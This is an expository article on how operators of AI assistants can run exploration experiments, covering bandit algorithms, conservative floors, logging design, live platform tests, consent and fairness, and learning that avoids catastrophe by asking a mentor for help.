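The last row uses the share of turns that developers rated in the logs of Google's coding assistant. At that rate, 10,000 conversations with one turn each would produce about 60 ratings, too few to detect a 5-point difference reliably. Returning to a standard error of 0.43 points would take about 1.7 million varied conversations and result in about 83,000 fewer approvals. An operator may therefore lose fewer approvals by collecting more reactions per conversation than by slightly improving the alternatives.

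Testing ten alternatives also makes the apparent winner look better than it is. If all ten truly have 75% approval and every user reacts, the highest measured rate will average about 77%. The operator should test the winner again on new conversations before adopting it.

If an alternative has 81% approval, adopting it gains 10,000 approvals per million conversations, which makes up for the 500 lost approvals within 50,000 conversations. Halving the standard error, however, means losing four times as many approvals. To experiment less, the operator can reduce the variation gradually as estimates improve, as in den Boer and Zwart's pricing rule, or experiment only when a test finds too little natural variation, as in Greedy-First.

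### Two answers side by side

When an assistant shows two vetted answers, the user can keep the better one, so the main drawback is the time it takes to read both. Users' choices identify the difference in reward between two answers if users compare them directly or a chain of comparisons links them. The choices don't show whether users would have been satisfied with either answer alone, or how they would have reacted to an answer that vetting removed.

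Random pairs waste many comparisons on answers a particular user is unlikely to want. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measured how much choosing pairs adaptively can reduce this waste. In its benchmark, students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, such as proofs, worked examples or guiding questions, and the student picks one. The paper's method, CODuel, learns from completed sessions which tastes are common, then adapts to each new student during the session.

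They score each pair by its strong regret, which adds up how far both answers fall short of the student's best option. If $U^*$ is the best answer's value and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the values of the two shown,

$$r=2U^*-U_1-U_2$$

Suppose three styles are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to a student. The three possible pairs have regrets of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so a random pair has an average regret of 0.33. Even a system that knew the student's tastes would have a regret of 0.1, because it must show two different styles. Random pairs therefore have an excess regret of 0.23.

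CODuel removed 44% to 48% of random pairs' excess regret on three sets of students, with topics the researchers had not used in development. This was slightly more than half the reduction achieved by a reference system that had the best settings for each student from the start. Some of CODuel's reduction comes from showing less popular styles less often, which leaves an operator with fewer records for evaluating those styles later.

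A language model simulated the students. Two authors also judged 204 comparisons as they thought the described students would. The model agreed with one author 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The simulation is therefore about as good as a second person at guessing what a described student would choose. Real students may choose differently, and their tastes may change during a session, but the benchmark keeps them fixed.

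### Asking the user

A question such as "Would you have preferred more detail?" takes the user a few seconds and doesn't require giving anyone a worse answer. An operator can also ask about answers it is unwilling to give, for example by asking whether users wanted a specific medication dose.

Users' replies show what they say they want, which may differ from how they would react to it. Someone who asks for more detail may stop reading a longer answer halfway through. Many users also don't reply. Suppose the operator asks 10,000 randomly chosen users, 2,000 reply, and 600 of those want more detail. That is 30% of those who replied, but the share among everyone asked could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, depending on what the other 8,000 want. If 9,000 had replied and 2,700 had wanted more detail, the range would be 27% to 37%. When few people reply, even a random sample leaves a wide range, and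 asking more people at the same reply rate won't narrow it.

### Counting successes or trying uncertain options

An assistant that learns about each user separately has few reactions to work with, so it is tempting to count what has worked and repeat it. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, compare this approach with a bandit algorithm in personal agents that choose among external services, such as several apps for ordering coffee. The frequency counter keeps a success rate for each user and service, and picks the service with the highest rate:

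$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{successes}}{\max(\text{attempts},1)}$$

An untried service has a rate of zero under this formula, so once any service has succeeded, the counter, like a greedy learner, never picks an untried one. Suppose a user wants service A on 60% of days and service B on 40%. If the agent happens to try B first and succeeds, it will keep choosing B and be right only 40% of the time.

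The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, adds a bonus to each service's predicted reward. The bonus is larger when the agent has less relevant experience with the service, so the agent can choose a service it hasn't tried. In both versions, a user can also name a service, which overrides the agent's choice and adds a record that may stop the frequency counter from repeatedly choosing the same service.

Gan and colleagues report that, in simulated tests, agents that kept these statistics outside the language model had lower regret and higher accuracy than agents that relied on the model's memory of past interactions. They also prove that the design eventually beats using the language model alone if the statistics converge to the user's true preferences. Frequency counting by itself doesn't guarantee that convergence.

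Thompson sampling also gives uncertain options a chance. The system randomly draws a plausible approval rate for each option from its current estimates, then shows the option with the highest draw. Draws for an option with few ratings vary widely, so it sometimes wins. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, used this method to choose which reader comments to display on a Korean webcomic platform. In a live test, they compared giving every comment the same neutral starting estimate with using a language model's guess about each comment's appeal. The guesses helped most when feedback was sparse.

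Such guesses can avoid some poor experiments, but they can also make mistakes slower to correct. The researchers gave each guess the weight of 40 displays, while the median comment had only 12 displays in a week, so the model's guess would still account for about 77% of that comment's estimate.

### Keeping performance above a floor

A conservative bandit experiments only while its total performance stays above a set floor. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this for a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a baseline at all times. If $r(a_i)$ is the average reward of the answer in conversation $i$, and $r(a_b)$ that of the usual answer, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the floor as

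$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}r(a_i)\ge(1-\alpha)\,t\,r(a_b)\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

The operator chooses $\alpha$, the share of the baseline it is willing to lose. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) explains that a larger $\alpha$ allows more exploration but also larger losses. In each round, the algorithm finds the answer an optimistic bandit would choose. It gives that answer if the floor would still hold, and otherwise gives the usual one (*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, 2020).

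If 80% of users approve of the usual answer and $\alpha=1\%$, the floor is 79.2%, which permits a loss of 0.8 approvals per 100 conversations. At first, a new answer might get no approval, so each experiment could lose 0.8 approvals, and the algorithm can run only one per 100 conversations. Once ratings establish that at least 70% of users approve of the new answer, each experiment loses at most 0.1 approvals, and the algorithm can run eight per 100 conversations. If ratings establish that at least 79.2% approve, the floor no longer restricts the new answer.

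Pessimistic learners stop trying unfamiliar answers because they penalise uncertainty when choosing. A conservative bandit keeps learning because it is pessimistic only when checking that its performance will stay above the floor, and remains optimistic when choosing what to try.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, 2026) adapts the idea to side-by-side comparisons, where the level of the rewards is unknown. The floor applies to the probability that the better of the two answers shown beats the best available one. Deb proves that simply reusing an earlier safety test can make regret grow in proportion to time. When the floor requires caution, the new algorithm pairs the usual answer with an informative alternative, so it learns from those rounds too. The constraint then adds an amount to the regret bound that doesn't grow with time. In experiments, algorithms without the constraint often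 fell below the floor.

A floor on total performance doesn't protect each user. In the example, performance would stay above the floor even if the new answer failed everyone who received it, and all of those people could belong to the same small group. An operator can set a separate floor for each group, but this allows less experimentation within each one.

Floors are also harder to enforce when earlier turns affect later ones. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* notes that returning to the baseline policy may not immediately rebuild the safety margin. For example, a tutor that has confused a student for five turns may not recover by returning to its usual method. It is impossible to guarantee that the learner's actual rewards never fall below what the baseline would have earned.

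### Choosing which answers to log

If the operator already has a new policy in mind, it can choose experiments that are especially informative about that policy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives the best propensities for inverse propensity weighting. If users approve of answer $a$ with a known probability $\mu(a,x)$ and the new policy would give it with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, the logging policy with the smallest error is

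$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\propto\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}$$

In the paper's example, a user would play one recommendation 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The new policy would show the popular one in only 10% of cases, but the formula raises this to 25% during the test. By the variance formula, the test then needs about 24% fewer records than running the new policy itself to reach the same precision. Users also benefit, because they play 30% of the recommendations instead of 18%.

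An operator rarely knows $\mu$, since that is what it is trying to learn. The paper shows that if the operator knows only which policy it wants to test, running that policy is best in the worst case. Rough estimates of $\mu$ can still help a great deal. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, a logging policy that chose among the ten with the highest estimated rewards gave as accurate an evaluation with 1,000 observations as uniform randomisation did with 100,000. But the policy under evaluation used only the ten truly best recommendations, so good estimates identified the ones it used. If the estimates wrongly rank a good answer below the top ten, a policy that logs only the top ten will never collect the evidence to correct the error.

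An operator with an existing log can also choose new data to fill its gaps. Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, combine the two sets of records and weight each one by its probability under the mixture of both policies. If a share $\alpha$ of the records is new, that probability is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)$$

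Suppose an operator has 9,000 records of brief answers, can collect 1,000 more, and wants to evaluate a policy that gives detailed answers 10% of the time. If answers of both lengths contribute equally to the variance, the best plan is to make all 1,000 new answers detailed. Detailed answers then make up 10% of the combined records, as they would under the new policy.

The method gives some probability to every answer that the new policy would use but the old log lacks. The estimate is then provably unbiased, even if the reward predictions used to plan the experiment are wrong. This assumes that users and their tastes are the same in both periods. If they have changed, the operator should collect new records of the brief answers too.

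### What live experiments cost and gained

Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured the costs and benefits of exploration separately in a four-week test on Facebook Watch. For some users, about 6% of recommendations were exploratory videos from unfamiliar creators, while others received no exploratory videos. Within each group, some users got recommendations from a model trained on exploration data and others from a model trained without it. The table shows the change in engagement relative to users who had neither exploratory videos nor the model trained on exploration data.

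| | Model trained without exploratory data | Model trained with exploratory data |
|---|---|---|
| No exploratory videos | Baseline | +0.28% |
| Exploratory videos | −0.53% | No significant change |

Replacing 6% of recommendations with exploratory videos reduced engagement by 0.53%, which suggests that these videos got about 9% less engagement than the ones they replaced. The better model roughly made up for this loss. Users who received both the exploratory videos and the better model also formed 3.5% more strong connections with creators, meaning repeated engagement with the same creator. These connections were correlated with later engagement.

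Exploration also helps a platform discover good videos, but ordinary A/B tests can miss this benefit because the platform then recommends those videos to everyone, including the control group. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a Google short-video service by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% share of the videos. The treatment group had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. The number of videos that got more than 1,000 positive interactions within a week, after the extra exposure had ended, rose by 58.5%. Over three months, the number reaching much higher totals rose by about 50%.

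In a separate four-week test, the researchers hid random parts of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that enlarging the useful catalogue would increase satisfaction, but say the benefit may level off. More direct evidence comes from a six-week test of a ranking system based on Thompson sampling, in which the number of satisfied daily users rose.

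Dividing the catalogue also affects the results. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) found that reducing the supply of exploratory posts cut completed views of them by 19%, while engagement with established content rose slightly. Both groups in a divided test have a smaller catalogue, so comparing them may still be fair, but engagement with exploratory content could be higher after a full launch.

Better targeting can make exploration less disruptive for users. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) filtered out users who were unlikely to enjoy a new item. Exploratory displays fell by 20%, but the number of items the system could recommend rose by 10%, and users were more satisfied with the exploratory content. However, this kind of filter stops the platform from learning whether the excluded users would have liked the item.

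A poor experiment may do more harm with an assistant than with a video recommender. A viewer can skip a dull video, but someone who needs help with a tax form may act on an unclear answer. The benefits also differ, because an assistant writes its answers on demand and has no catalogue to build up. The closest equivalent to adding a good video is discovering a style of answer that the assistant can use with many people.

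### Who bears the cost

Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration can burden the current user while mostly benefiting later ones, which may be unfair. The burden and benefit were split this way in the Facebook Watch test, where engagement fell among users who saw exploratory videos without the improved model and rose among those who had the improved model without exploratory videos.

Kannan and colleagues describe the stronger objection that it can be repugnant to harm one person today for the possible benefit of hypothetical people later. Their example is knowingly giving a patient in a medical trial a drug thought to be inferior. But they also note that failing to explore can be unfair, and cite research that attributes unfair predictive policing to a lack of exploration. A police department that sends patrols only where it expects crime will not find out if it is wrong about other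 areas. Similarly, if an assistant never tries the style that suits a small group, that group keeps getting less suitable answers because of the operator's caution.

The objection is weaker when the operator doesn't know which vetted answer is better. Choosing at random then causes the current user no expected loss, even if one answer later turns out to be worse. The person who bears a loss may also benefit from the experiment, but only if they keep using the assistant. Someone who has 1,000 conversations under the 1% budget gets about ten experimental answers and loses half an approval on average. If the experiment leads to a 1-point improvement, that person recovers the loss in 50 more conversations.

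Consent is a separate problem. Users can see a side-by-side comparison and decline to choose. Someone who receives a single randomly chosen answer can't tell that it was an experiment, and terms of service that permit testing don't describe the alternative answer. An operator could experiment only on volunteers, but they may have unusual tastes, just like people who ask for more detail, so their approval rate can't be used as an estimate for everyone else. Asking for consent protects users but can reintroduce the lack of overlap that the experiment was meant to fix.

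### Errors that cannot be undone

Average loss is a poor measure of harm if one bad answer can do permanent damage, such as by leading someone to take a dangerous dose. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that methods relying on a safe fallback generally assume a limit on how bad any single error can be. They also assume that the fallback exceeds the safety requirement by a known margin. Without a limit on the severity of errors, no amount of good performance would be certain to make up for a single mistake.

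Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this is a basic conflict for a very ambitious kind of learner. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then never again.
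2. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that is guaranteed to succeed in every computable world can't ignore this one, so it must eventually try again. The same reasoning applies after every further try, so it tries the action infinitely often.
4. If each try has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero.

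If each try carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 5,000 tries is below 1%. The agent avoids destruction only if it becomes unable to cause it, which the researchers call being incapacitated. The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a state in which rewards stay close to the maximum forever, since it could then safely stop exploring.

The theorem doesn't apply to an operator who randomises among vetted answers, because that operator has given up on finding the best answer overall. But it does show why some such restriction is necessary. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the expected benefit no longer justifies the risk, even though it may miss something better.

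One proposal is for a learner in a dangerous environment to leave exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. An agent called Mentee does this, handing over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. A proof shows that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, focus on the total risk of catastrophe. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it throughout is

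$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

A low average error rate is not enough, because a system that is 99.999% safe in each conversation has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million conversations without a catastrophe.

Their learner asks the mentor about unfamiliar situations and reuses the advice in similar ones. This requires a smoothness condition, under which advice that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even then, they prove that in general a learner must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can fall to zero.

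Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards. Independence may come slowly, though. With $n$ features describing each situation, their bound on regret after $T$ steps grows like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

With ten features, the bound on average regret falls by only about half over a million steps, and describing an assistant's conversations takes far more than ten features.

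A mentor can make an assistant safer without revealing what users prefer. In the 2024 model, the learner never observes rewards, only what the mentor would do. If a doctor who reviews an assistant's medical answers always recommends a brief, cautious reply, the assistant will learn to give that reply, and its log will contain no reactions to a fuller one. Cohen and colleagues and the 2025 paper both cite Kosoy's result that a learner can do better than its mentor if the number of situations is finite and the mentor has some chance of choosing the best action. The second requirement is the overlap condition applied to the mentor.
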